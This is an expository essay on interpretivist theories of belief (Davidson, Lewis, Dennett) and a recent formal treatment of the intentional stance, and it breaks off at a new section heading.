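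None of this would work if Kurt might believe anything at all about the weather, so the interpreter assumes that he is mostly right about it and works out what his words mean on that basis. Once she has done that for many sentences, she can identify his mistakes. If he takes back "Es regnet" as soon as he sees the sprinkler, she should say that he wrongly believed it was raining. If he sees the sprinkler and keeps saying it, the words may mean only that water is falling. Davidson uses the word "charity" for the assumption that a speaker is largely right and largely consistent.

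In *Belief and the Basis of Meaning* he compares the interpreter's problem to one in decision theory. Someone who turns down a bet on a horse may doubt that the horse will win, or may not care about the prize. Her choices depend on both her degrees of belief and her desires, and we cannot observe either separately. Frank Ramsey had found a way to separate them. Suppose a woman prefers prize $A$ to prize $B$, and doesn't care in itself whether some event $E$ happens. We offer her a choice between getting $A$ if $E$ happens and $B$ if it doesn't, and getting $B$ if $E$ happens and $A$ if it doesn't. If she is indifferent between these gambles, then, writing $p$ for her degree of belief in $E$ and $u$ for how much she wants each prize,

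$$p\,u(A)+(1-p)\,u(B)=p\,u(B)+(1-p)\,u(A).$$

This simplifies to $(2p-1)(u(A)-u(B))=0$. She prefers $A$, so $u(A)$ and $u(B)$ differ and $p$ must be ½. We can then use this event of known probability to measure her other desires, and use those to measure her other degrees of belief.

The calculation assumes that she weighs prizes by their probabilities. If she picked gambles at random, we could learn nothing from her indifference. So we have to treat her as rational to find out what she believes, and Davidson thought the same was true of interpreting speech. *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* quotes his conclusion that beliefs are "best understood in their role of rationalizing choices or preferences".

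### Why charity is more than a rule of thumb

Davidson claimed that if we could find no way of interpreting a creature as largely consistent and largely right by our own standards, we would have no reason to think that it had beliefs or was saying anything. He did not think a mind could be wrong about nearly everything. This is much stronger than treating charity as practical advice, which anyone can accept. A traveller, for example, does well to assume that strangers are sensible, and can give up the assumption about a particular stranger if it works badly.

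One argument for this is that an interpreter who doesn't assume charity cannot begin to interpret anyone. But that seems to show only that some minds would be unreadable. A doctor has to assume that thermometers mostly work in order to take anyone's temperature, but her patients would have temperatures even if every thermometer were broken.

Davidson has a better argument, about what gives a belief its subject. In "Thought and Talk" (1975), he claims that a belief can be about something only against a background of "endless true beliefs" about it. Stoutland discusses this passage in *Realism and Anti-Realism in Davidson's Philosophy of Language, II*. We say that some ancient people believed that the earth was flat. If they also had no idea that it was a large, solid body, or that they were standing on it, we would doubt that they were thinking about the earth at all. Similarly, Kurt can be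 wrong about whether it is raining because he is right about so much else, such as that rain is wet and falls from the sky. On this argument, general error is impossible because the mistaken beliefs would no longer be about anything in particular.

A realist like Fodor would reject the premise. On his account, a symbol means rain because of its lawful connection with rain, whatever else the thinker believes. A small child may think that the sun is a lamp that somebody carries across the sky and blows out at night. She is wrong about almost everything concerning the sun, but she still seems to be thinking about it, because she is looking at it and pointing to it. Davidson can accommodate some of this. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides charity into coherence, which concerns the speaker's consistency, and correspondence, which requires the interpreter to assume that the speaker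 is responding to the same features of the world that the interpreter would respond to in the speaker's place. Correspondence therefore makes the child's surroundings important in determining what her thoughts are about. Even so, it remains unclear how many other true beliefs a thinker needs in order to have a belief about something, and "endless" looks too strong.

Charity also doesn't require people to be rational all the time. Kurt can contradict himself, or believe through wishful thinking that he is a better driver than he is. The interpreter recognises these as lapses because most of Kurt's other attitudes make sense.

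### The argument that meaning is public

Davidson held that once an interpreter has learned everything she can from a speaker's behaviour and surroundings, there are no further facts about what the speaker believes. In "A Coherence Theory of Truth and Knowledge", he wrote that what "a fully informed interpreter could learn about what a speaker means is all ...", and he said the same about what the speaker believes. Cameron (2013), in *Aliens, Dreams and Strange Machines*, thinks the context makes clear that this interpreter has no information about the speaker's inner workings. Nor can she already be informed about the speaker's beliefs, since, as Byrne points out in *Interpretivism*, the claim would then be empty.

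Byrne thinks Davidson relied at least partly on the idea that meaning must be publicly available, which he associates with Wittgenstein.

1. Children learn what words mean from what the people around them say and do in observable circumstances.
2. So observable behaviour and circumstances must determine what words mean.
3. Meaning and belief depend on each other so closely that whatever determines a speaker's meanings determines his beliefs too.

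The second step does not follow from the first, because we often learn facts that our evidence does not determine. A three-year-old may have heard people call a few dozen animals "dog". Everything she has heard fits the hypothesis that the word applies to dogs and also to any fox born after 2040. She still learns the right meaning, because she generalises the way the people who taught her do. If human beings are also much alike inside, children could similarly form correct views about other people's inner states without evidence that rules out every alternative.

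Davidson's defenders can answer that the fully informed interpreter has much more evidence than a child. She knows what speakers would say about the foxes, and that is enough to dismiss the strange hypothesis. But then facts about how children learn no longer support the argument, and we need another reason to think that all possible behaviour settles what speakers mean. One candidate is that language is for communication. If two people would always agree about when to use a word, a hidden difference in what they meant by it could never cause a misunderstanding between them, so it is hard to see why that difference should count as a difference in meaning.

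This is fairly persuasive about words but less so about beliefs, because many beliefs never enter into communication. The third step is supposed to extend the conclusion to beliefs. If Kurt holds "Es regnet" true and we know what it means, we can infer one of his beliefs, but we can't do the same for a belief he has no sentence for.

The demand for publicity also raises a problem for Davidson's starting point. Holding a sentence true is itself an attitude, so an interpreter who begins with a list of sentences that Kurt holds true already has some information about Kurt's mind. Byrne argues that, if publicity is the motive, the official evidence should ultimately consist only of things like bodily movements and sounds.

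### Lewis on the facts about Karl

David Lewis put forward a different version of the problem in the same year as *Belief and the Basis of Meaning*. According to Stalnaker, in *Lewis on Intentionality*, it began as a response to Davidson. Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, supposes that we know everything about a man called Karl as a physical system. We know how he moves, what light and sound reach him, and the same things about all of his parts down to the particles. We also know his physical history and what would have happened to him in other circumstances. Lewis calls this information P. From P, we have to work out

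- Ao, Karl's beliefs and desires as we would express them in our language,
- Ak, his beliefs and desires as he would express them in his own, and
- M, what the sentences of his language mean.

Lewis asks "how do the facts determine these facts?", not how anyone could work them out, which nobody could ever do. He sometimes speaks of a mighty knower who works out the rest from P, but he says we can take or leave this figure. Similarly, a perfect chess player might see at once that White can force a win, but the position and the rules would determine this without her. Lewis assumes that P determines Karl's attitudes to whatever extent anything does, so that two physically identical Karls could not differ in what they believed.

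Something has to connect P with the attitudes, as the rules of chess connect the position with the win. For Lewis, it is our common-sense theory of persons, the same sort of theory that supplies the clauses of a Ramsey sentence. If someone has beliefs and desires at all, they must more or less conform to it. He lists six principles but allows that some may be redundant and others missing.

Lewis's version of charity is more careful than the instruction to find Karl largely right. In general, we should take Karl to believe what he ought to believe and desire what he ought to desire, but if his evidence was misleading, we should ascribe to him the mistakes we would have made in his place. Lewis suggests that there must be a single method of learning from experience that would lead from our evidence to roughly our beliefs, and from Karl's evidence to roughly his. There must also be a common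 set of basic values that would yield roughly our desires given our beliefs, and roughly Karl's desires given his beliefs. The match is only approximate because upbringing makes a difference. Karl may, for example, have learned to like raw eel. If someone has heard nothing but a pattering on the window, we should ascribe to him the false belief that it is raining, even if that makes him right less often.

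The rationalization principle says that Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. Lewis would spell this out with decision theory: of all the ways in which Karl could behave at a given moment, the one he actually produces should have the highest expected utility, or tie for it. Suppose that he sets out with an umbrella. Let a dry walk without an umbrella be worth 10 to him, a walk with an umbrella 8 in any weather, and a soaking 0. If $c$ is his degree of belief that it will rain, taking the umbrella is worth 8 and leaving it is worth $10(1-c)$. He does at least as well by taking it if

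$$8\ \ge\ 10(1-c),\quad\text{that is, if } c\ge 0.2.$$

If Karl hates carrying umbrellas, so that a walk with one is worth only 3, $c$ must be at least 0.7. The action rules out many combinations of belief and desire but leaves many others. The principle of charity rules out more. If Karl has just looked at black clouds, we should not say that he thinks rain is unlikely and loves umbrellas unless something else he does supports it.

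Lewis uses "behaviour" to mean movements, such as the paths Karl's fingers follow, and not actions, such as signing a cheque. Fodor doubts that there are useful generalisations about mere movements. Lewis doesn't need to identify Karl's actions before ascribing attitudes to him, because the mighty knower could try every complete assignment of beliefs and desires and see which one made the best sense of all the movements together. Lewis also allows us to restate the principle in terms of actions, which P and Ao jointly determine.

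The remaining principles are about language. Truthfulness links meanings to what people want and expect when they talk. If "Ionlay!" means that a lion is present, Karl should normally want not to say it unless there is a lion, should believe that there is one when he hears it, and should expect others to do likewise. Generativity requires M to assign truth conditions by rules that we could state finitely, preferably simple ones. Manifestation requires that Karl's beliefs normally show in what he is disposed to say, unless he has some reason for deception or secrecy. The triangle principle requires that if a sentence of his language and one of ours have the same truth condition, he believes what they express to the same degree whichever sentence we use to report it.

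Lewis treats Davidson's problem as part of this larger one. Davidson's problem is to take the sentences Karl believes in his own language and find what they mean and how to express his beliefs in ours. Lewis suspects that this part alone leaves a great deal undetermined. Davidson's method, as Lewis reconstructs it, doesn't use Karl's non-verbal behaviour to settle his beliefs, and it leaves out the social practice of language. Lewis prefers to begin with everything Karl does and all the evidence he has had, and to fix his beliefs and desires by rationalization and charity, treating speech as one more kind of behaviour. He works out what Karl's words mean only after that.

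### Whether Lewis is an interpretivist

Philosophers disagree about whether Lewis is an interpretivist. Hattiangadi and Stefansson list his paper with Davidson's among the classic statements of interpretivism. Byrne says that Lewis is certainly not an interpretivist, because Byrne counts a theory as interpretivist only if the judgements of an ideal interpreter are an indispensable part of it. Elliott, in *Radical Misinterpretation*, counts the interpretivist reading as one of several myths about Lewis.

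The 1974 paper encourages the confusion because, although P includes everything inside Karl, the six principles hardly use it. They concern his movements, his evidence and his dispositions to speak, and a being with quite different insides could apparently satisfy them too. Lewis's later formulations, which Elliott quotes, do apply to inner states. For example, a state we interpret as an intention to raise one's hand should typically cause the hand to go up. If no inner state had that effect, Karl would lack the intention, however his arm moved.

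In that version Lewis believes in inner causes as firmly as Fodor does, but he gives a different account of their content. Fodor thinks a belief has its effects partly because of the form of a meaningful symbol. According to Elliott, Lewis regarded contents as labels that we assign to states to keep track of their causal roles, much as we assign numbers to temperatures. The numbers mirror relations of hotter and colder, but a warm bath doesn't represent the number 40. So Lewis could leave it to brain science whether there are sentences in the head. Elliott also stresses that Lewis required only a modest degree of rationality, since it is common sense that people are often irrational.

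In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) moves even further from Davidson. He had asked about Karl in isolation, but now thinks we should look for the scheme of interpretation that works best for Karl's kind, presumably human beings. He compares Karl to a calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C. A certain hardware state counts as having the number 6099241494 in register 17 because of what that state does in calculators of this model. Lewis says that a defective 58C in this state still has the number in register 17, even though the state may do something else in that machine. Likewise, Karl could believe that he is a fool because he is in the state that normally plays the role of this belief in human beings, although it has different effects in him.

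It follows that an interpreter could know everything about Karl's behavioural dispositions and still be wrong about what he believes. She would also need to know what state he was in and what that state does in other people. Lewis acknowledges that it seems odd for Karl's beliefs to depend on what causes what in somebody else's head. He accepts some of that dependence because he thinks it equally odd to say that a mental state must have its usual effects in everyone who has it.

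### Davidson on animals

Lewis's preferred method can begin without language, so he has no special difficulty with creatures that don't speak. Davidson thought that only creatures with language have beliefs. *Davidson on Believers* explains that he denied that animals have propositional attitudes, but not that they have cognitive capacities of some kind.

Davidson discusses an example from Norman Malcolm. A dog chases a neighbour's cat, which runs towards an oak but swerves at the last moment and climbs a maple. The dog misses the swerve, runs to the oak and stands with its paws against the trunk, barking. Malcolm finds it natural to say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak. Davidson asks what exactly the dog is supposed to think. If the oak is also the oldest tree in sight, does the dog think that the cat went up the oldest tree in sight? We can settle such questions about a person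 by talking to them. Davidson also doubts that the dog has enough general beliefs about trees, such as that they grow and need water, to have any belief about a tree.

We can investigate some of this without words. We could see whether the dog runs to the oak or to the place where it last lost the cat, if those are different. Lewis also offers a way to handle the remaining distinctions. In Elliott's example, Karl watches someone sneaking through the shadows and cannot see that it is Bernard. The content that best captures how this belief affects Karl is that the person in front of him is sneaking, but we can truly say that he believes Bernard is sneaking, because Bernard is the person he is watching. Similarly, the dog's belief might be that the cat is up the thing in front of it, and "oak" might be our word for that thing, in which case the dog needs no beliefs about kinds of tree.

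Davidson's main argument is that a creature has beliefs only if it has the concept of belief, and has that concept only if it has language. This argument doesn't depend on whether we can find the right words for the dog's belief. To support the first claim, he describes a man who thinks there is a coin in his pocket, finds the pocket empty and is surprised. Davidson says that to be surprised, the man must notice a contrast between what he believed and how things are, so he must understand that beliefs can be false. To support the second, Davidson suggests that we come to understand this contrast by communicating with others about a shared world. He admitted that he couldn't prove this was the only way.

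The first claim is more doubtful. When the dog finally looks at the maple and sees the cat there, it may startle, leave the oak and run to the maple. It had an expectation, saw something that conflicted with it and changed its behaviour. This requires sensitivity to error, but it does not obviously require the thought that one was wrong. Davidson may reserve the word "surprise" for creatures that have this thought, but then he needs a further argument that only creatures capable of surprise have beliefs.

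Some readers take Davidson to claim only that we could never confirm that a creature without language has thoughts. This apparently more moderate claim is hard to reconcile with his view that a speaker's beliefs consist only of what an interpreter could learn. If the same is true of dogs, and nobody could confirm that they have beliefs, then they have none.

Human infants are an even harder case for Davidson. A child learning her first words has to pick out what adults are talking about and try to get what she wants, and we ordinarily explain this by her beliefs and desires. Davidson thought that language and thought develop together, and that we have no good vocabulary for the stages in between. He may be right that we attribute too much to a child of ten months when we say "she believes that the cup is empty". But if she looks into the cup, puts it down and reaches for the jug, that description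 lets us predict much of what she does, and Davidson offers no alternative to it.

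## Dennett: attitudes as patterns in behaviour

Davidson and Lewis asked how the facts about a person could fix his beliefs. Daniel Dennett came to interpretivism by asking the more practical question of how we predict what something will do next. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he imagines someone playing chess against a computer. She can try to predict its moves in three ways, which he calls stances.

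If she takes the physical stance, she works out what the machine will do from its physical state and the laws of nature. In principle she could trace the electricity from her keystroke to the printed reply, but this would take longer than the game. People mostly use this stance when something has gone wrong. For example, they predict that a computer won't respond because it isn't plugged in.

From the design stance, she ignores what the machine is made of and assumes that it works as its makers intended. If she has a copy of the program, she can work out the machine's move by following the instructions herself. Similarly, we can look at an alarm clock's setting and predict when it will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery.

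Even in 1971, the best chess programs were too complicated for their own designers to predict in this way. The player does better to take the intentional stance, asking which move would be best for an opponent that wants to win and knows the rules and the position. This stance is riskier than the design stance because it fails when the program plays badly as well as when the machine breaks down. She can change stances as her purposes change, and return to the physical stance if she has to repair the machine.

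At this point Dennett claimed only that treating the computer as if it had beliefs was useful. He said that whether we called them beliefs made no difference to the predictions. Ten years later he made a much stronger claim.

### What the strategy involves

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) breaks the intentional strategy into steps. We first decide to treat something as a rational agent, then work out what it ought to believe, given its situation and purpose. Next we work out what it ought to want, and predict that it will do whatever would best satisfy those desires if those beliefs were true.

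The main rule for beliefs is to ascribe to the agent every truth that is relevant to its interests and available from its experience. A guest at a party will know where the drinks are but probably not the ratio of people in spectacles to people in trousers, although he could easily have counted them. False beliefs need a special explanation, which itself relies mostly on true beliefs. A man who wrongly thinks there is a snake on the barstool is still right that he is in a bar, that the stool is a yard away and that he seems to see a snake. Dennett guesses that at least nine-tenths of anyone's beliefs fall under the main rule, so he agrees with Davidson that believers are mostly right.

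We start by ascribing desires for survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, then add desires for whatever the agent thinks is the best way of getting them. Once the agent can talk, we can ascribe far more specific desires, such as for a two-egg mushroom omelette and half a bottle of white Burgundy. But Dennett thinks language makes attitudes look more precise than they are. He imagines a customer asking for some baked beans and the waiter replying, "Yes sir. How many?" If we all had to answer such questions, we would get used to naming a number, and might come to think we had wanted exactly that many beans all along. Dennett suspects we are misled in a similar way when we picture beliefs as sentences stored in the head.

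We also start by assuming that the agent is perfectly rational, and lower our estimate when it does something foolish. The strategy seldom picks out a single action, but it rules out many. In a typical chess position, perhaps half a dozen of the legal moves are worth considering. The strategy works on animals too. If a mouse can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another, we know which way it will go without knowing anything about its training. Dennett expects the strategy to work on any creature shaped by natural selection, even on another planet, because its ancestors survived by responding sensibly to their surroundings.

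*True Believers* then claims that being a believer is nothing more than being reliably predictable in this way. Someone believes that it will rain if that belief is part of the interpretation that best predicts what she does. Successful prediction is therefore more than evidence that she has beliefs, though a few lucky guesses would not be enough.

Chisholm would object that this defines beliefs by what it is rational to do given one's other beliefs and desires, which brings back the circle he found in behaviourism. Klempner quotes Dennett's answer, which compares attitudes to valences in chemistry. We explain one element's valence (roughly, how many bonds its atoms form) by reference to the valences of others, but the whole system is still testable because it predicts which compounds will form. Dennett similarly tests a whole set of attitudes against behaviour instead of trying to define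 them one by one.

### The Martians on Wall Street

Robert Nozick objected by imagining Martians, much cleverer than we are, who could predict the movement of every particle in a human body. They would no more need the intentional stance to predict what we do than an engineer needs it to predict what a thermostat does. If we are believers only because others find it useful to treat us as believers, we would apparently not be believers from the Martians' point of view.

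Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing something real. They watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors, and predict the exact movements of his fingers on the telephone and vibrations of his vocal cords. But he could have placed the order in countless other ways, or a colleague could have placed it for him, and the effect on the market would have been much the same. If the Martians don't see that all these movements would count as the same order, they have missed a fact about Wall Street, however good their physics is.

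To show how useful such facts are, Dennett has a Martian compete with a human being at prediction. They both watch Mrs Gardner answer the telephone. She asks whether her husband is bringing the boss home to dinner, and tells him to pick up a bottle of wine and drive carefully. The human predicts that within the hour a car will stop in the drive and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after calculating the path of every vehicle the car might hit on the way. He can't understand how his rival managed with so little information. (Dennett points out a flaw in the story. The Martian makes a bet with the human, so he already treats at least one human being as having beliefs and desires.)

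This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that beliefs exist only in an observer's interpretation, because although we can choose whether to take the intentional stance, its success isn't up to us. The reply is less effective against Fodor, who can agree that the Martians have missed the stockbroker's beliefs and add that those beliefs are states in the stockbroker's brain.

### When is a pattern real?

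In a later paper, *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) uses printed dots to explain what he means by a real pattern. The paper shows six frames, A to F, each with ten rows of ninety dots. The same program produced all six. It printed alternating runs of ten black and ten white dots across each row, starting with black, which would give five black bars, but it also added random noise. Frame D is nearly perfect, while A and C have 25 per cent noise and the bars are still visible. Frame F has so much noise that nobody could tell it from a random scatter.

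He then asks how much information we would have to send for someone else to reproduce a frame exactly. Reporting the colour of every dot in turn takes 900 bits, because there are 900 dots and each is either black or white. This record, called a bit map, works for any frame. Frame D can be sent in a shorter message that gives the rule for the bars and then lists the few dots that break it. Dennett holds that a pattern exists in some data if there is a description of the data more efficient than the bit map, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". He takes the idea from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who defined a random series as one that has no description shorter than itself.

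We can work out roughly how much noise a pattern can survive. It takes about 10 bits to give the position of one dot among 900, so a list of exceptions soon becomes long. More economical codes exist. If each dot independently has a probability $p$ of being the wrong colour, information theory gives the shortest possible average length for describing the errors as

$$900\,[-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)]\ \text{bits}.$$

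The table leaves out the few extra bits needed for the rule about the bars.

| Proportion of wrong dots | Bits to list the wrong dots | Bits with the best code |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 73 |
| 10% | 900 | 422 |
| 25%, as in frames A and C | 2,250 | 730 |
| 50% | 4,500 | 900 |

At 25 per cent noise, listing the exceptions takes a much longer message than sending the bit map, but a better code is still about a fifth shorter than the bit map. The bars in A and C therefore pass Dennett's test. At 50 per cent noise, the rule about the bars does not shorten the message.

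A short name for a frame, such as "F", is not enough to transmit it, because the receiver has to know which frame the name stands for. A system with a name for every possible frame of 900 dots would need names up to 900 bits long.

On this test, a pattern exists whether or not anyone notices it. If we converted one of the noisier frames into a string of letters and digits, most people would see no order in it, but the order would still be there. Which patterns we look for does depend on us. In *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, Gładziejewski (2025) suggests that human learning can be understood as extracting real patterns from sensory input.

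Two people can see different patterns in the same data without either being mistaken. Dennett imagines Jones and Brown betting on the next dot in a series. Jones uses the simple rule about the bars and accepts a lot of errors. Brown has found some order in what Jones regards as noise, so he makes fewer errors but has to do more calculation. If Jones is wrong a third of the time and Brown one time in twenty, and each bet wins or loses a pound, Jones makes about 33 pence a bet on average and Brown makes 90 pence. But if Brown's calculations take three times as long, Jones makes a pound for every 90 pence that Brown makes. Brown may call Jones's bars an illusion, but Jones can reply that he profits from using them.

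Dennett thinks we make the same trade when we explain people by their beliefs and desires. We could predict somebody more accurately if we knew more about her brain, but we accept some errors in return for a method we can use quickly.

### Chess in the Game of Life

Dots on a page don't do anything, so Dennett turns next to the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented. It takes place on a grid of square cells, each either on or off. At every tick, a cell's next state depends on how many of its eight neighbours are on. If exactly two are on, the cell stays as it is. If exactly three are on, the cell will be on at the next tick. Otherwise it will be off.

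When three cells in a row are on and all the cells around them are off, each end cell has only one neighbour that is on, so it goes off. The middle cell has two, so it stays on. The cells directly above and below the middle one each have three, so they come on. The row has become a column, and at the next tick it will turn back into a row.

This one rule lets us predict everything that will ever happen on the grid, and nothing on it is hidden. We can also ignore the rule and describe larger objects. A group of five cells called a glider reproduces its shape one square further along the diagonal every four ticks. Another group, an eater, can destroy a glider in four ticks and then repair itself. These descriptions let us predict a good deal without calculating individual cells, though the predictions can fail if stray debris gets in the way.

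Mathematicians have proved that gliders and similar parts could in principle make up a universal computer, which could run any chess program. The writer William Poundstone calculated that a self-reproducing machine containing such a computer would need about $10^{13}$ cells. If each cell were a millimetre square, the screen would be about three kilometres across. Someone watching it could predict what happens next by calculating the states of trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of ticks. If she realised that the machine was playing chess, and knew which gliders stood for which moves, she could instead work out White's best move.

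The example makes it very plausible that a pattern can be real without being anything over and above the cells. However, it doesn't show whether a pattern in outward behaviour is enough for belief. The machine on the grid works by moving symbols for board positions, and Fodor requires a believer to have inner symbols of this sort, so he could accept everything Dennett says about the machine.

### Between Fodor and fiction

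Dennett calls his view a mild realism and compares beliefs to centres of gravity. We can use a chair's centre of gravity to work out whether the chair will tip over, but we would not find it by taking the chair apart, and it may not even be in the wood. Dennett also defines "Dennett's lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere that would enclose every sock he has ever lost. This point is just as well defined as a centre of gravity, but no one has any use for it. He thinks we should take centres of gravity seriously because they help us describe real forces, and beliefs because they help us describe real patterns in what people do.

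Dennett places himself on a scale with four other philosophers. Fodor is at one end, because he thinks the pattern we see in behaviour must also exist as a pattern of structures in the brain. Davidson comes next, followed by Dennett. Both find the pattern in observable behaviour, but Dennett allows correct interpretations of the same person to disagree more than Davidson does. Richard Rorty comes after Dennett, and thinks the pattern exists only in the eyes of those who see it. The eliminativist Paul Churchland is at the far end.

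Dennett argues against Rorty by contrasting everyday psychology with astrology. Astrologers also see elaborate patterns in human affairs, but nobody has got rich by betting on those patterns, only by selling them to others. Churchland accepts that everyday psychology predicts very well, but expects neuroscientists to find something so much better that we will stop talking about beliefs. Dennett agrees that a complete description of the nervous system would predict more, but thinks it might be so cumbersome that we would have no reason to switch, just as we still talk about tables even though we have physics.

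Dennett has given his critics some reason to think he regards beliefs as fictions. In *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, Fodor and Lepore quote his 1987 summary of an emerging consensus among interpretivists that, "strictly speaking, ontologically speaking", there are no beliefs, though in practice we can't do without talking about them. This is hard to reconcile with his 1981 claim that belief is a perfectly objective phenomenon. *Real Patterns* is closer to the 1981 claim. If beliefs were mere fictions, they would not explain why the bets on Mrs Gardner's husband succeed.

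### Thermostats and lecterns

We can also predict a thermostat from the intentional stance, by supposing that it wants the room to be at 20 degrees and turns off the boiler when it believes the room has got there. Dennett even describes the lectern he is speaking from as a rational agent, which stays put because it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. If being predictable in this way is enough for the lectern to have beliefs, then everything has beliefs.

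Dennett replies that the intentional stance is no help with the lectern, because we already knew the lectern would do nothing and chose its beliefs and desires to fit. With people and animals, we can use the stance to learn things we had no other practical way of finding out.

This seems right, but it doesn't follow from the test in *Real Patterns*. The story about the civilised world is much shorter than a complete record of where the lectern was at every moment of the year, so by that test alone it picks out a real pattern. To exclude the lectern, Dennett has to compare the story with other short descriptions as well as with the bit map. "It stays where it is" is shorter and predicts just as much. "It turns the boiler off at 20 degrees" does nearly as well for a simple thermostat. Nobody knows of a comparable description of a stockbroker that leaves out what he believes and wants. So whether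 something counts as a believer seems to depend partly on which other descriptions would predict its behaviour, and Dennett doesn't say exactly how to compare them.

Dennett is willing to grant the thermostat very thin beliefs. It has no idea what heat or a boiler is, and we could connect the same mechanism to a water tank to control the level, or to a train to control the speed. At most, it believes that something is too much one way or the other. We say its belief is about the boiler only because somebody has connected it to one.

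Dennett then imagines improving the thermostat. He gives it an eye that can recognise shivering people, an ear so that someone can tell it how cold it is, and enough knowledge of geography to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December. It also chooses and buys its own fuel. With each addition, the device could do fewer other jobs without internal changes, and fewer interpretations of its states make sense of everything it does. Eventually only one interpretation is left in practice, though others always remain possible in principle. Dennett is then happy to say that the device has beliefs about heat and about this particular room. He thinks there is no point between the thermostat and us at which real belief suddenly begins.

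Dennett's account draws no sharp line between having beliefs and lacking them, which some readers will find unsatisfying, but many ordinary properties, such as being bald, have no sharp line either. More importantly, although Dennett defines belief by behaviour, he concludes that anything with beliefs like ours must be enormously complicated inside, because nothing with a very simple interior could behave in the ways those beliefs require.

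### Does the pattern need an inner copy?

Fodor would say that this concedes his main point. If people reliably behave as though they had certain beliefs, something inside them must explain it, most naturally the beliefs themselves. On this view, behaviour is like a noisy frame of dots. An orderly process produces it, and tiredness, slips and distractions blur the result.

Dennett agrees that something inside people must explain their behaviour, but not that it must have the same structure as the pattern we see. He supports this with a second set of frames. He had made the first set by adding noise to sharp bars. For the second, he scattered black dots so that they were thickest around five evenly spaced columns and gradually thinned out on either side. He then repeatedly placed a narrow slot, three dots high, at random over the frame and changed all the dots in it to the majority colour.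 This produced fairly sharp bars, though no step contained a rule for drawing bars with sharp edges.

Dennett argues that "five black bars" remains a good description of both frames, even though we could tell which method had produced each by examining the edges closely. Similarly, evolution and learning could give people sensible habits of thought that aren't written down anywhere in the brain, just as birds' wings conform to principles of aerodynamics without containing a written copy of them. Some of the apparent precision of our beliefs may also come from the words we use to express them, as with the baked beans.

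But Dennett takes the case for inner sentences seriously. Engineers find that making a system slightly more capable often requires a huge increase in its internal complexity. A brain is finite, yet it can keep learning new words and theories almost without limit, so it must represent things very efficiently, and the only model we have for this is language. In 1981 he expected some loose version of Fodor's hypothesis to turn out true, but he objected to treating it as obvious, or as what we already mean when we say that someone believes something.

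Dennett's frames show that the pattern in our behaviour doesn't by itself prove a matching pattern in the brain, but they don't show that human beings lack one. Fodor's best evidence is about trains of thought, such as Sherlock Holmes's reasoning from a ventilator and a bell-rope to a snake, and there is nothing comparable to explain in the frames of dots.

### The intentional stance in mathematics

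Several researchers have tried to state precisely what it is for a system to behave as if it had beliefs and goals. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, gave conditions for interpreting a system's internal states as beliefs about a problem it is trying to solve. (A POMDP is a decision problem in which the agent cannot observe everything that matters.) McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, leave internal states out of their account. They explain their approach informally in that paper and give the proofs in *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025).

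They represent a system as what they call a transducer, which describes only its outward behaviour. At each step, a transducer gives a probability for every possible output. Once it has produced an output and received an input, it turns into another transducer, which does the same for the next step. Two machines that would respond with the same probabilities to every possible series of inputs are therefore the same transducer, whatever they have inside. The comparison includes inputs that the machines never receive, so it covers behavioural dispositions as well as actual behaviour.

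To ascribe beliefs and a goal to the system, McGregor and colleagues imagine an environment for it. This takes the system's actions as inputs and returns what the system senses, together with a signal for success or no success that the system can't detect. They call it a teleo-environment. It represents the world as the system supposedly believes it to be, which may be nothing like the world it is in. Write $\pi$ for the system's behaviour and $\varepsilon$ for the teleo-environment. The ascription is permissible if no other behaviour $\pi'$ would have a better chance of succeeding at least once:

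$$P(\text{success at least once}\mid \pi,\varepsilon)\ \ge\ P(\text{success at least once}\mid \pi',\varepsilon)\quad\text{for every }\pi'.$$

In general, many different ascriptions are permissible for the same system. McGregor and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because it lets us choose how to take the intentional stance as well as whether to take it.

They prove that if an ascription is permissible now, an updated version of it will be permissible at the next step. The update follows Bayes's rule, except that the system must also assume it has not yet succeeded. Suppose a robot has a 0.9 chance of success at its first step. If it succeeds, it enters room X, where pressing button A would bring a second success. If it fails, it enters room Y, where only button B brings success. It can't tell the rooms apart. Ordinary updating would make it 90 per cent confident that it was in X,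 so it would press A. But it needs to succeed only once, and if it is in X, it already has. It should therefore act as though it were in Y and press B. This makes success certain, whereas pressing A would leave the chance at 0.9.

They also prove that an ascription can single out a system's behaviour as uniquely best if and only if the system is deterministic, meaning that it never leaves anything to chance. If a system sometimes chooses at random and still does as well as possible, the options it chooses between must be equally good, so its behaviour is not uniquely best. For a deterministic system, we can always invent an environment in which any departure from its actual behaviour would permanently ruin its chances.

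The lectern is an example, since it always stays put and so behaves perfectly for something that believes it will lose everything if it moves. The theorem means that we can't separate agents from everything else just by asking whether some set of beliefs and goals would make a system's behaviour rational. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet show that one permissible ascription is better or more natural than another, and that they have therefore left out Dennett's idea that the stance is much more useful for some systems than for others. Their ascriptions are also too coarse to distinguish between believing that there are seven biscuits in a jar and believing that the square of the number of biscuits is 49.

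They suspect that limits on what real systems can remember and compute may provide a way to rank ascriptions, but the theorem about updating can fail to hold under such limits. In a simple version of a well-known puzzle, a driver must take the second exit to get home, but the exits look alike and he can't remember whether he has passed one. He never gets home if he always drives on or always turns off. If he drives on with probability $q$ at each exit, his chance of getting home is $q(1-q)$, so he does best to toss a coin each time, which gives him a one in four chance. Once he has passed the first exit, he would do best to take the next one for certain, but he will still toss a coin. His behaviour is the best available to a driver with no memory, but we can't explain it by beliefs that he updates along the road.

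## Who the interpreter is, and whether behaviour can settle the facts

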